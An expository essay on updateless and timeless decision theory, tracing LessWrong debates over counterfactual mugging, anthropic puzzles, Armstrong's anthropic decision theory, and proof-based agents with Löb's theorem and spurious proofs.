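where M(f, E) is now the probability of the histories E if the agent follows f everywhere. It finds the best function, f\*, and returns f\*(X) when X arrives. In the numbered-copies game there are four possible policies:

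| Choice on seeing 1 | Choice on seeing 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Both lose |
| A | B | Both win |
| B | A | Both win |
| B | B | Both lose |

Two policies still tie for best, but the tie is now harmless. The calculation doesn't use the copy's number, so both copies do the same calculation and break the tie the same way. If they choose "A for 1, B for 2", each copy then looks up its number, and copy 1 plays A while copy 2 plays B.

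UDT1 can fail even without ties. In a later LessWrong comment's version of the game, both copies prefer the same one of the two winning combinations, but copy 1 still has no clear way to infer copy 2's choice from its own output. LessWrong's wiki entry gives a similar example with money. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. Suppose a UDT1 agent treats that other answer as independent and gives it a probability r of being "$20". Choosing $20 is then worth 20r and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − r), so if r is below 1/3, the agent asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands and never gets the $20 that UDT1.1 gets.

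One LessWrong writer defended UDT1 on the grounds that the designer can choose any mathematical intuition. With an intuition on which "S returns A on input 1" implies "S returns B on input 2", a UDT1 agent wins the numbered-copies game. Another writer called this cheating, because the designer has picked the winning policy and built it into the intuition. The defense shows that some UDT1 agents succeed, but Dai needed a rule that finds the winning policy without the designer supplying it, and UDT1.1 provides one.

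This reliability requires more computation. With ten possible inputs and two possible outputs, UDT1 has to work out at most 20 values, while UDT1.1 has to compare 1,024 policies. A real agent could receive far more than ten different inputs. For simplicity, Dai had presented even UDT1 as a brute-force search, and he expected a practical program to need something cleverer.

### How TDT and UDT differ

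| | TDT | UDT1 | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Updated on observations | Held before any observation | Held before any observation |
| What the agent picks | An output, given what it has seen | An output for the input it has received | A whole policy |
| How it works out what follows | A causal graph with nodes for computations | Mathematical intuition about programs | Mathematical intuition about programs |
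| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Pays | Pays |

In many problems, TDT and UDT recommend the same act for different reasons. AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) reduces UDT to choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated before conditioning on anything. In the comments, AlephNeil applied this to Parfit's hitchhiker. Being left in the desert is worth 0, getting home is worth 10, and paying the driver costs 1. Once you are home, keeping the money is worth 10 and paying is worth 9, so someone who conditions on being home keeps it. Averaged over the whole problem, the strategy of paying is worth 9 and the strategy of refusing is worth 0, so UDT pays. A TDT agent does condition on being home, but it also pays, because it reasons that if it weren't going to pay, it would still be in the desert.

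Yudkowsky also thought the theories represent the world differently, with Dai's using one large computation that contains separate copies of S, and his own using a graph in which other nodes may be correlated with you without being your copies. The contrast is smaller than he suggested, because Dai's logical consequences also cover programs like S′ that aren't copies of S. The remaining difference is that Yudkowsky's graph shows the assumed links, so a reader can dispute them, while Dai's theory leaves them to the mathematical intuition.

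The LessWrong entry describes TDT as closer in spirit to CDT, and UDT as closer to EDT. It also quotes Nate Soares, who later wrote a paper with Yudkowsky on functional decision theory. Soares recalled that Dai never endorsed using causal graphs to reason about what would follow from a different output, and hoped instead for an account based on the ordinary conditional probabilities of an agent that is uncertain about logical facts.

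AlephNeil argued that UDT permits smoking in the lesion case, although a theory close to EDT might be expected to forbid it. In Newcomb's problem, Omega reads the agent's code but doesn't write it. A lesion that makes people smoke without changing what they want must have partly determined the code before the agent could choose. UDT is meant to work out what the code *should* be, so it disregards the part the lesion determined, and with it the correlation between lesion and choice. One reader who otherwise admired the post thought this looked like cheating, since AlephNeil had redrawn the problem to get the right answer. The criticism is partly fair, because Dai's formula would give the same result only if the mathematical intuition treated the lesion as independent of the agent's output, which the formula doesn't require.

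Choosing policies also changes how an agent handles threats. In LessWrong's example, Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, carrying out the threat only adds to her losses, and standard game theory rejects plans that rely on such threats. Suppose a theft costs Alice $50, retaliation costs her another $200, and Bob is certain to steal if she wouldn't retaliate. If he steals with probability t when she would retaliate, a policy of retaliation costs her $250t on average, while letting thefts go costs her $50. Under UDT, she should adopt the policy of retaliating if t is below 20%, and follow it even if Bob steals anyway.

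### Where the name came from

Yudkowsky appears to have coined the word "updateless". Dai's post mentions it only in a note he added later. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky referred to Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theory. Nesov, who had been writing about a "no-updating approach" for months, then adopted what he called Yudkowsky's suggestion and used the abbreviation UDT. Yudkowsky had also tried "Nesov-Dai decision theory", because both men seemed to consider Nesov's idea the important one.

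In the same comment, Yudkowsky argued for the theory much as he had argued for TDT. An agent that expects to meet counterfactual muggers, and can edit itself, will want to become one that pays them. Dai had found a simple algorithm that produces this behavior, so Yudkowsky thought people might have to accept it unless somebody found a simpler one.

### Why pay once you know you have lost?

Many of Nesov's readers thought it absurd to pay. One argued that precommitting is rational only before the toss, since that is what the "pre" means, and that rational people should take account of new information. A commenter called MBlume replied that you should do whatever your past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge and your current preferences. MBlume then noticed that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin was going to land tails and would have committed to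 refusing, so the rule works only if the past self knows about the game but not how the coin will land. Another reader asked why anyone should evaluate the choice from that state of information instead of their actual one, which wins "at least in this world".

A reader who worked on AI systems that stay stable when they modify themselves answered that any agent that refuses to pay will edit itself into one that pays. This is a good reason to build an agent that pays, but a weaker reason to pay after seeing tails. An updating agent edits itself to do well in games whose coin flips it hasn't seen, so it has nothing to gain by editing itself to pay in this one.

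Others suggested that you might be the simulation Omega uses to make its prediction, in which case your $100 brings the real you $10,000. Finney and Drescher had considered the same idea for Newcomb's problem. A commenter showed that this reasoning can lead to a bad choice if you base your odds on the number of simulations. Suppose Omega asks for $101 after one side of the coin, pays only $100 after the other, and runs two simulations of you to make the prediction. If you consider yourself equally likely to be any of the three people asked, you have a 2/3 chance of being simulated. Paying then seems to gain you (2/3 × $100) − (1/3 × $101) = $33. Yet a policy of paying loses 50 cents on average, so an updateless agent refuses.

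One of Nesov's readers offered an everyday version of the problem. A company comes to your street with the last two tickets in a lottery, one of which must win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbor Bob spends $100 on one of them for you, and it loses. Should you pay him back? Two people said they would. Others objected that you will keep living near Bob and want more such favors from him, but you will never see Omega again. The example makes paying feel natural mostly for reasons that Nesov had deliberately excluded from his problem.

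In a later variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay in both cases always end up $9,900 ahead, and people who always refuse get nothing. This is a strong argument against refusing but a weaker one against updating, because an evidentialist who has seen heads can treat paying as evidence that they would have paid after tails too. They can therefore pay without giving any weight to the world where the coin landed tails. In Nesov's original case, the only benefit of paying is in a world that the agent knows isn't its own, so Dai's theory gives no reason to pay to someone who cares only about what happens from now on in this world.

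### Where do the prior probabilities come from?

In July 2009, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asked where people who would pay got the 0.5 in their calculation. In Nesov's story, you learn about the coin and its result at the same moment, so you never thought this particular coin was equally likely to land either way.

It doesn't matter to Dai's agent when the news arrives, because its weights on the different programs are part of its design. One commenter described every probability in the theory as dating from when the agent's creator built it. Dai explained that a real AI would care about all possible programs, or more generally all mathematical structures. It would identify the ones it might be in by checking which call it with its present memories and perceptions as input. For puzzles like the mugging, he assumed that Omega had already given the agent enough evidence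 to trust Omega's description of the game.

Whether the agent should pay can still depend on the weights. A commenter named Caspian invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* to pay Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise contains Omega, who has not yet tossed its coin. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only when p is below about 33%.

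Yudkowsky answered that he would have no reason to suspect he should change his response to Omega unless he knew about No-mega. Another reader said that once you have met Omega, its existence is practically certain and No-mega's is still very unlikely. But that reply relies on updating. Refusing to pay Omega also earns money in worlds where No-mega appears and Omega never does, and an updateless agent keeps counting those worlds after it has met Omega. The agent pays Omega only if it initially gave No-megas less than about half as much weight as Omegas. That weighting seems reasonable, since Nesov's story gives no reason to expect No-megas at all, but Dai's theory doesn't determine what weights an agent should start with.

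### Is the theory true by definition?

Dai raised a difficulty soon after posting. In his example, Omega asks two people to each write an AI. The AIs face Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other without seeing each other's source code. Each programmer receives their own AI's total score. Dai thought both programmers would want their AIs to defect, even if this meant adding an exception to a timeless or updateless algorithm, and he disliked exceptions.

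Dai tried an alternative, which someone called "pass the buck" decision theory, in which the AI works out and follows the complete table of responses that its creator would have written with unlimited time. Yudkowsky replied that TDT needs no exception. A TDT agent cooperates only if doing so makes the other agent's cooperation sufficiently more likely, so it defects if programmers often add secret exceptions. Dai came to agree that TDT agents would defect when too many opponents were likely to defect. But he also observed that if nobody can tell the two kinds of AI apart, his alternative does at least as well as TDT in the same world. Since a world full of AIs using his alternative does worse than a world full of TDT agents, the choice between the two theories was itself a Prisoner's Dilemma.

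Nesov made a more basic complaint after Yudkowsky summarized TDT. He described UDT as the choice of a whole strategy and called the idea "rather vacuous". An agent that follows the best strategy has no reason to wish it followed another, so UDT is reflectively consistent almost by definition, but it gives little guidance on what to prefer or how to find the strategy. Yudkowsky answered that Dai's version was a genuine theory because it makes the correct decision for the situation at hand, without having to fix a strategy once and for all from a privileged vantage point.

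The numbered copies weakened that defense by showing that Dai's local rule doesn't always find the best strategy, and UDT1.1 dropped the rule. Even so, Nesov's charge is only partly right. "Use the probabilities you had before observing anything" is a definite instruction, and it leads to a different choice in the mugging than CDT, EDT or TDT does. But he was right that the hard part of the problem is now in M.

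Dai gave an example of how much depends on M. Two UDT agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, and the second sees the first's move before choosing. Because the second agent doesn't update on that move, the two decisions can stay linked and both agents can cooperate. But if the second agent has enough computing power to simulate the first completely, its mathematical intuition calculates the first agent's move. No uncertainty is then left to connect the two decisions, so the second agent defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. The second would have done better with an intuition that didn't fully simulate the first, but under the theory an agent can't choose how its intuition works. Dai added the case to what he called the pile of unsolved problems.

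## How was updateless choice applied to puzzles about copies and observers?

Dai had come to decision theory through puzzles about copies. In UDT, an agent facing such a puzzle doesn't need to decide which copy it is, because it chooses for all of them. It adds up the effects its answer would have in each possible world, through every copy that receives the same input. A world with more copies can therefore matter more to the choice, but because the agent never updates, it doesn't treat that world as more probable.

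Dai applied updateless choice to the presumptuous philosopher, a case that Bostrom had devised against the *self-indication assumption* (SIA). Under SIA, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers who might exist, whereas the self-sampling assumption (SSA) includes only those who do exist. In Bostrom's case, physicists have narrowed their options to two theories, and so far the evidence favors neither. There are a trillion trillion observers if the first theory is true, and a trillion times as many if the second is. A simple experiment would settle the question, but a philosopher calls it unnecessary because, under SIA, the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely.

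In Dai's version, the experiment costs a dollar. If the first theory is true, people who skip the experiment and assume the second will build a power plant that explodes and kills someone. Under UDT, the two theories keep equal weights. But a trillion times as many people face the choice if the second theory is true, so a policy of skipping the experiment saves a trillion dollars for each person it kills. An agent that adds up everybody's gains and losses, and values a life at $10 million, will skip it, as the philosopher advised. If the agent instead cares about the average result in each world, the number of people cancels out, so it weighs one dollar against one death and runs the experiment.

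Dai concluded that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones. One response is to adjust one's ethics to fit firm views about probability, and another is to do the reverse. Dai had gone back and forth between the two. He also acknowledged a third response, that beliefs and values shouldn't be so closely connected and the whole approach is a mistake.

### Eighteen green rooms

In "Outlawing Anthropics", a LessWrong post from September 2009, Yudkowsky used copies to argue against updating on anthropic evidence. His thought experiment uses a binary digit of pi that you don't know as a coin flip. If the digit is 1, an experimenter creates 18 copies of you in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0, the experimenter creates 2 in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. You wake up in a green room. By Bayes' rule, you should now be 90% confident that the digit is 1.

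The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. The deal goes ahead only if they all say yes. You care about all the copies equally, so only the total matters:

| | Digit is 1 | Digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in green rooms | 18 × $1 = $18 | 2 × $1 = $2 |
| Copies in red rooms | 2 × −$3 = −$6 | 18 × −$3 = −$54 |
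| Total | $12 | −$52 |

Before the experiment, a policy of accepting is worth (0.5 × $12) − (0.5 × $52) = −$20. To a copy that has updated on seeing green, accepting is worth (0.9 × $12) − (0.1 × $52) = $5.60. An agent that updates will therefore plan to refuse but accept once it sees green, even though it already knew that some of its copies would see green.

Yudkowsky at first suspected that he had counted the green copies twice, once in the probability and once in the winnings. But the conflict remained when he replaced the money with paperclips. In this version, an agent that cares only about paperclips can accept a bet that creates one if the digit is 1 and destroys three if it is 0. The bet's expected value is −1 paperclip before the agent updates and +0.6 after. He took this as evidence that an agent able to edit itself would stop updating on anthropic evidence.

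Yudkowsky disliked one consequence of giving up anthropic reasoning. He thought that people who did so would have to conclude that they were *Boltzmann brains*, observers that form by chance from random fluctuations, complete with false memories. Such brains could vastly outnumber ordinary ones in a universe that lasts long enough. Dai answered that a UDT agent would not draw this conclusion, because it regards itself as being both kinds of brain. It would note only that it could do most of its good near the ordinary ones.

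Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should take only its share of the responsibility. If the digit is 1, you are one of 18 copies that jointly create a paperclip, and if it is 0, you are one of two that jointly destroy three. Accepting then has an expected value of (0.9 × 1/18) − (0.1 × 3/2) = −0.1, so you refuse. Dividing by the number of copies exactly cancels the update, since 0.9/18 and 0.1/2 are both 0.05. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww", and Bostrom's rule does seem to make you update and then undo the update.

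The commenter Psy-Kosh restated the puzzle without copies. Twenty people each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and everyone who draws green votes on the same deal. The arithmetic is the same, but few would deny that a person who draws green should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good point. It means that the problem in his puzzle isn't specific to anthropic evidence. Either Bayesian updating is flawed in general, or the voters misuse a correct probability.

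Another reply supports the second diagnosis by supposing that each person with a green marble plays a separate game, with its own payments. There are then 18 games worth $12 each if the bucket is mostly green, and 2 games that lose $52 each if it is mostly red. In advance, accepting has an expected value of (0.5 × $216) − (0.5 × $104) = $56, so the plan and the updated choice agree. The 90% probability is the right one to use when each person's answer settles their own game, but not when the voters settle a single game together, because having more green voters raises the probability without making the payment happen more often.

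Robin Hanson thought it was a huge leap to blame anthropic updating. Game theory has many ordinary cases in which people plan one thing and later prefer another, and he wanted to try the usual remedies before accepting a new one. Dai answered that he and Yudkowsky blamed Bayesian updating in general, and that UDT seemed to solve every such case involving one agent. Hanson pointed out that the ordinary cases all involve several agents, so he found it odd to claim success in cases with only one.

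Dai then examined one of those cases, a costly threat to punish cheating, much like Alice's threat to Bob. UDT can favor carrying out such a threat, because the policy deters cheating. But a would-be cheat can reason in the same way and resolve to cheat whatever it predicts the other player will do, expecting that player to foresee this and conclude that punishment is pointless. In standard game theory, players reason backwards from the last move, when nobody has a reason to punish. Dai admitted that this method no longer seemed reasonable under UDT and he didn't know what could replace it, so Hanson had found a gap in the theory.

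### The driver who doesn't ask where he is

On 16 September 2009, Dai posted his discussion of the absent-minded driver, who can't tell two highway exits apart and does best by planning to continue with probability 2/3 at each. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry had denied that the driver's reasoning on the road conflicts with this plan, which they called *planning-optimal*. A choice is *action-optimal* if the driver has no reason to depart from it at one exit, given that he will follow it at the other.

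Dai didn't dispute their arithmetic, but he asked why they wanted action-optimality when the driver could remember or recompute the plan and carry it out. Action-optimality is more complicated, requires a probability of being at the first exit, and has two defects that the plan lacks.

One problem is that action-optimality can approve bad plans. Suppose the first exit pays 1, the second pays 0, and driving past both pays 2. The best plan is always to continue. But a driver who always exits knows that he is at the first exit and expects to leave at the second if he reaches it, so continuing now would get him 0 instead of 1. Always exiting is therefore action-optimal too, even though it pays half as much.

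The other defect is that there may be no action-optimal choice even when a best plan exists. This happens in the original problem if the driver can't randomize. His best plan is then to always continue, for a payoff of 1. But at a junction, a driver with this plan thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving now looks worth (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 4) = 2. A driver who always exits would also gain by deviating, because continuing once would take him to the exit worth 4.

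Dai modeled the trip in UDT as a short program that calls the driver's decision algorithm at each junction with a random string as input. Without estimating which junction it is at, the algorithm averages the final payoff over all possible strings and finds that it should return "exit" for a third of them.

Dai rejected the idea that eminent economists had missed this because they were foolish. He guessed that the simple answer may have looked too obvious to publish, or too alien for humans to follow. The economists also weren't thinking about an AI that can rewrite its decision procedure, and they were working on one puzzle while he was considering a whole collection.

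Several commenters focused on the faulty calculation at the junction. One let the driver's belief about his location vary with the probability p of continuing. This gives an expected payoff of (8p − 6p²)/(p + 1), which is highest at about p = 0.53, still below 2/3. The commenter attributed the shortfall to double counting. Yudkowsky praised this analysis as a solution, but Dai replied that finding the error was the easy part. He wanted a general procedure that chooses well and also makes sense as an account of belief, and he conceded that UDT wasn't very satisfying as an account of belief. In a note added in 2016, Yudkowsky agreed that he had misunderstood Dai's point.

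### Selfless and selfish Beauties

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived updateless answers from explicit principles. He submitted *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) as a preprint on 28 October 2011 and began a series of LessWrong posts about it four days later. He described anthropic decision theory (ADT) as the anthropic version of the more general UDT.

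Armstrong's starting point was that a probability doesn't determine what Sleeping Beauty should do. Whenever she wakes, she may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, the result that leads to two awakenings. Suppose she cares about the total winnings. If she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and treats each purchase separately, as a causal theorist would, she will pay up to £2/3. She will pay the same if she gives tails 1/2 but, like an evidential theorist, counts both purchases after tails. Someone who saw only her bets couldn't tell which view she held. (Combining the 2/3 with both purchases would push her price up to £4/5, which is the double counting that Yudkowsky had suspected in his own puzzle.)

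ADT uses only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2. As Armstrong (2017) stated them in a revision of *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, its principles are these:

- Agents can commit themselves to a later decision, unless the later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences.
- How a problem arose is irrelevant if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same.
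- Two problems deserve the same decision if they have the same setup, the same possible combinations of choices and the same utilities for each agent. Identical copies must choose alike, so combinations in which they differ don't count.

A selfless Beauty cares only about some cause, such as the number of paperclips, and puts all her winnings towards it. On Sunday she reasons that buying at price x will cost x after heads and earn 2(1 − x) after tails, an expected gain of 1 − 3x/2, so she commits to buying below £2/3. A Beauty who cares about the *average* welfare of her awakened selves counts the gain after tails as 1 − x, because her two awakened selves each get that amount. Her expected gain is 1/2 − x, so she buys below £1/2.

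The first principle doesn't cover selfish copies, because each wants the money for herself. Armstrong applied an early form of the third principle to them in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (Armstrong, 2011). A selfish copy who buys loses x after heads and gains 1 − x after tails, as the averaging Beauty does, so she too should pay up to £0.50. She and the selfless Beauty can name different prices even when they agree about every fact, including the coin's chance of landing tails.

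The selfish case was the weakest part. Dai asked how much a selfish copy should pay for a ticket that wins on heads after learning that she is in Room 1, where a copy exists whichever way the coin lands. Armstrong calculated that she would commit beforehand to paying up to 2/3 of the prize, but would pay only 1/2 once she knew her room. Learning her room changes whom she cares about, so a selfish agent's later choices differ from her plans.

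In Dai's second example, which involved no copies, someone tosses a coin, tells 99 people how it landed, and tells one person the opposite. If you hear "heads", a $1 ticket on heads seems to be worth almost $0.99. Armstrong got that figure by averaging over all 100 people, but Dai pointed out that in the Room 1 case Armstrong had averaged only over people who might be "me". If you average only over those who heard "heads", a ticket bought for $x gains $(1 − x) if the coin landed heads and loses $x if it landed tails, so it is worth only $0.50. An agent that followed this rule would hardly ever learn anything. Armstrong tentatively answered that the rule must account for more people hearing "heads" when the coin lands heads. Dai's objection seems right against the 2011 version, which had brought back the reference class problem as a question about whose welfare to average.

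In 2017 Armstrong divided selfishness into two kinds. In his example, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White are identical people who both exist after tails, but only one of them, chosen with equal probability, exists after heads. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she ignores Snow White's loss in the world where only Snow White exists. Her expected gain from buying at £x is then −x/4 + (1 − x)/2, which is positive below £2/3. If she also cares about whichever psychologically identical person exists after heads, her price is £1/2, as before.

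Under ADT, agents who aren't identical can still coordinate through a *self-confirming linking*, a constraint on their joint choices that becomes true if they both believe it. "We will choose alike" can be such a linking, but "we will choose differently" can't, because two similar agents who both believed it would reason the same way and make the same choice. Armstrong left open how different agents should divide the gains from cooperating.

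### What Dai had wanted to solve

In June 2012 Dai listed ten problems that had motivated the first version of UDT. *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai, 2012) begins with Sleeping Beauty, followed by the general problem of uncertainty about one's own place in the world. A third anthropic problem is quantum immortality, the idea that you should expect to survive anything because some branch of the universe always contains a living version of you. A fourth, how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist, could also count as anthropic. The other six concern AI agents that care only about their own inputs, logical uncertainty, universes that no computer could simulate, the nature of decisions, Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

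A reader objected that you don't need UDT to reason about quantum immortality, because CDT and EDT lead to the same choices once you have decided how much you value each branch. Dai replied that before UDT he hadn't understood how a decision could affect the branches. He had even considered the idea that a decision selects the branch where your consciousness continues. He added that his interest was mostly philosophical and had not begun with AI.

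### Does a bet settle a belief?

Critics answer that Beauty still seems to believe something about the coin when she wakes, whatever she would pay for a coupon. One LessWrong contributor found it ironic that Dai had invented UDT to understand anthropic reasoning, since UDT mostly avoided the problem. The contributor argued that somebody who goes through many duplications will see heads with some frequency, and wanted to know what that frequency is. Dai replied that he had already described UDT as turning such questions into ethical ones.

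Armstrong's reply went further, arguing that the usual reasons for assigning probabilities stop giving a single answer in these cases. 100 runs of Sleeping Beauty produce about 150 awakenings. If she guesses tails every time, she is right at about 100 of the awakenings but in only about 50 of the runs. Someone who assigns a probability of 1/2 should expect to be wrong half the time, but that could mean half of her guesses or half of the runs. Arguments based on bets that guarantee a loss don't settle the answer either, until she has said how much her copies care about each other's money.

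That is a good reason to think "what is the probability of tails?" is less definite than it sounds, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks beliefs should be judged by something other than scores and bets. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* uses "pragmatism" for the view that beliefs are reasonable only if you use them to make choices that meet the standards of decision theory. It rejects this view as poorly motivated, and adds that even by pragmatism's standards, an evidential theorist who updates doesn't always do worse than one who doesn't.

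*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* disputes Armstrong's conclusion from within UDT. It argues that an updateless agent can respond to evidence for SSA or SIA much as it does to ordinary evidence, and that our experience so far may already strongly favor one of them. However, the agent would need to start with some weight on each kind of selfishness, and someone still has to choose those weights.

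## How were the theories turned into mathematics between 2010 and 2012?

In 2009, timeless and updateless decision theory both required an agent to compare what would follow from each output it might give, but neither included a method for working this out. Someone had to draw the arrows in a TDT agent's graph, and the "mathematical intuition" in *Towards a New Decision Theory* was a placeholder. Working out what would follow is difficult because a deterministic program gives only one output. If it outputs "one box", then "this program outputs 'two boxes'" is false in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false, and it isn't obvious what would follow if it were true. Soares and Fallenstein later called such logically impossible suppositions *counterpossibles* in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

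Most theories of rational choice avoid the problem by treating the agent as separate from its environment, with set channels between the two, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out. One can then feed each action into the environment and see what results. Dai's agent, by contrast, is part of the program whose result it wants to improve, and the program's code need not mark where the agent ends and the rest of the world begins.

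A few people worked on this on LessWrong and a private mailing list. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posted as cousin_it, wrote many of the main posts. Nesov supplied several of the ideas. Benja Fallenstein, later a researcher at MIRI, noticed the most serious flaw, and Patrick LaVictoire, who posted as orthonormal, asked for a formal example of it. Nisan Stiennon wrote out some of the proofs in full.

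### An agent that looks for proofs

Slepnev posted *What a reduction of "could" could look like* on 12 August 2010. It describes two programs. One, agent(), returns a number that stands for an action. The other, world(), runs agent() somewhere inside itself and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both.

For Newcomb's problem, let 1 mean taking one box and 2 mean taking both. The world program then does the following:

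1. It runs agent(). If the result is 1, it puts 1,000,000 in the second box, and otherwise it puts in nothing.
2. It runs agent() again. If the result is 1, it returns the contents of the second box. If the result is 2, it returns those contents plus 1,000.

The first run represents the prediction and the second represents the choice. Slepnev's agent uses a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what programs do. The agent goes through every proof up to a fixed length, collects the theorems of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u", and outputs the a paired with the largest u.

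Two such theorems are easy to prove: "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000". Proving them only requires tracing what world() does with each number, not how agent() works. The agent therefore takes one box.

It's surprising that this works, because in ordinary logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. The agent outputs 1, so "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5,000,000,000" is true. If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take both boxes. But then world() would return 1,000, the "if" part would be true and the "then" part false, and the formal system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system is consistent, no such proof exists. The agent may collect many theorems about actions it won't take, but the theorem it acts on has to be correct, because acting on it makes its "if" part true.

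The agent can't use this argument itself, because it would have to prove that its formal system is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The agent can choose because it can't rule out either action during the search, even though it has complete access to its own code. In 2006 Dai had claimed that an agent learns its decision only by making it, and Slepnev now had a program that behaved this way.

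One reader wondered why the agent needed proofs, when it could replace the calls to agent() with 1 and then 2, run world() each time, and pick the number that gave the better result. That works when the calls are easy to find, but Nesov gave a case where they aren't. The predictor might run a differently written program, agent2(), that always returns the same number as agent(). Replacing only the calls to agent() would leave the prediction fixed, and the agent would take both boxes for the same reason a causal decision theorist does. An agent that searches for proofs can prove that the two programs are equivalent and account for both. Dai had asked for this when he said that a choice has logical consequences as well as computational ones.

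Slepnev made only modest claims for the result. It assumes that world() depends only on which number agent() returns, because a world that inspects the agent's code could be written to punish any given program. The search would also take far too long on a real computer. And the agent can reason this way about its own alternatives but not about another agent's, because its own action doesn't make a theorem about the other agent true.

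### Five dollars or ten

The "if" in these theorems can mislead an agent even in a trivial choice. Suppose action 1 pays $5 and action 2 pays $10, and the agent acts on the first theorems it finds that rank the two. If it finds "if I take action 1, I get $5" and "if I take action 2, I get $0", it takes the $5. The second theorem is true only because the agent believed it and so never takes action 2. This became known as the five-and-ten problem, and LessWrong writers called the proof of the misleading theorem a *spurious proof*.

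The same fault could affect Dai's mathematical intuition. In a comment on Slepnev's post, a reader imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an intuition that assigns 99% probability to both "action 1 pays 1" and "action 2 pays 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, the first only because the agent doesn't take action 1, so one can't catch a bad intuition by checking whether it assigns high probabilities to falsehoods. Slepnev concluded that such an intuition could be both completely truthful and "evil".

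The remaining step was to show that a formal system could prove a statement that is true only because the agent acts on it. This requires *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let X be any statement. The theorem is that if S proves "if S proves X, then X", then S proves X.

The proof uses a statement L that refers to itself and amounts to "if S proves L, then X".

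1. Suppose S proves L. Then S proves "if S proves L, then X". S can also verify that it proves L, so it proves X.
2. S can carry out step 1 itself, so S proves "if S proves L, then S proves X".
3. By assumption, S proves "if S proves X, then X". Combining this with step 2, S proves "if S proves L, then X".
4. That statement is L. So S proves L and, by step 1, X.

The assumption is that S *proves* the conditional, not just that the conditional is true. "If S proves that 2 = 1, then 2 = 1" is true of any consistent system, because such a system doesn't prove that 2 = 1. Yudkowsky's plain-language guide of 2008, *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, has a puzzle that blurs this distinction. The reader has to find the mistake in an apparent proof that every statement without a proof is true, and therefore that 2 = 1.

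Slepnev credited Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs threaten UDT, and in March 2012 he gave a worked example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent uses a separate routine to search for proofs. If the routine returns a valid proof that some action yields u and that every other action yields at most u, the agent takes that action. The routine looks for a proof of only one statement, X: "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5".

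Suppose X has a proof. The routine will find it, and the agent will check it and take action 1. The first half of X is then true because the world pays $5 for action 1. The second half is true because the agent takes no other action. This reasoning uses only the programs' source code, so the formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, X is provable. The agent therefore receives a valid proof and takes $5 when it could have had $10.

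Slepnev had designed this search routine to mislead the agent, but he thought that a programmer could build a bad one by accident. If the world does a long calculation before it pays the $10, the genuine proof that action 2 is better has to follow that calculation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and may be much shorter. An agent built to save time by starting with the actions likely to have short proofs could then end up with $5. An opponent who exchanges source code with the agent might also leave a spurious proof where the agent is likely to look first.

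The August 2010 agent avoids the problem by collecting every theorem up to its length limit before it acts. If the limit is long enough for the genuine proof that action 2 pays $10, the agent will find that proof and take the $10. But the world program doesn't show how long the limit needs to be.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov formulated a repair around April 2011, under which an agent that proves it won't take some action should take that action at once. A proof that the agent won't take an action lets it prove anything about what that action would bring. The rule ensures that a trustworthy formal system never contains such a proof.

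In December 2011 Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* combined this rule with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will eventually stop. No ordinary program can do this in every case. With the oracle, the agent no longer needs to limit the length of the proofs it considers. To find out whether a statement has a proof of any length, it can write a program that goes through all proofs and stops if it finds one that proves the statement, then ask the oracle whether that program stops.

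In the model, A is the agent, U is the world program and S is the formal system. The agent does the following:

1. If S proves that A() ≠ a for some action a, it returns a. Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe".
2. For every action a, it finds a utility u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such u, the agent gives up.
3. It returns the action with the highest utility.

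In Newcomb's problem, S can prove from U's code alone that one-boxing pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing pays 1,000. If S could also prove that one-boxing pays 42, it would prove that the agent doesn't one-box, because one-boxing can't pay both amounts. By step 1, the agent would then one-box, and S would have proved something false. This can't happen if S is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, so each action has exactly one provable payoff and the agent takes one box.

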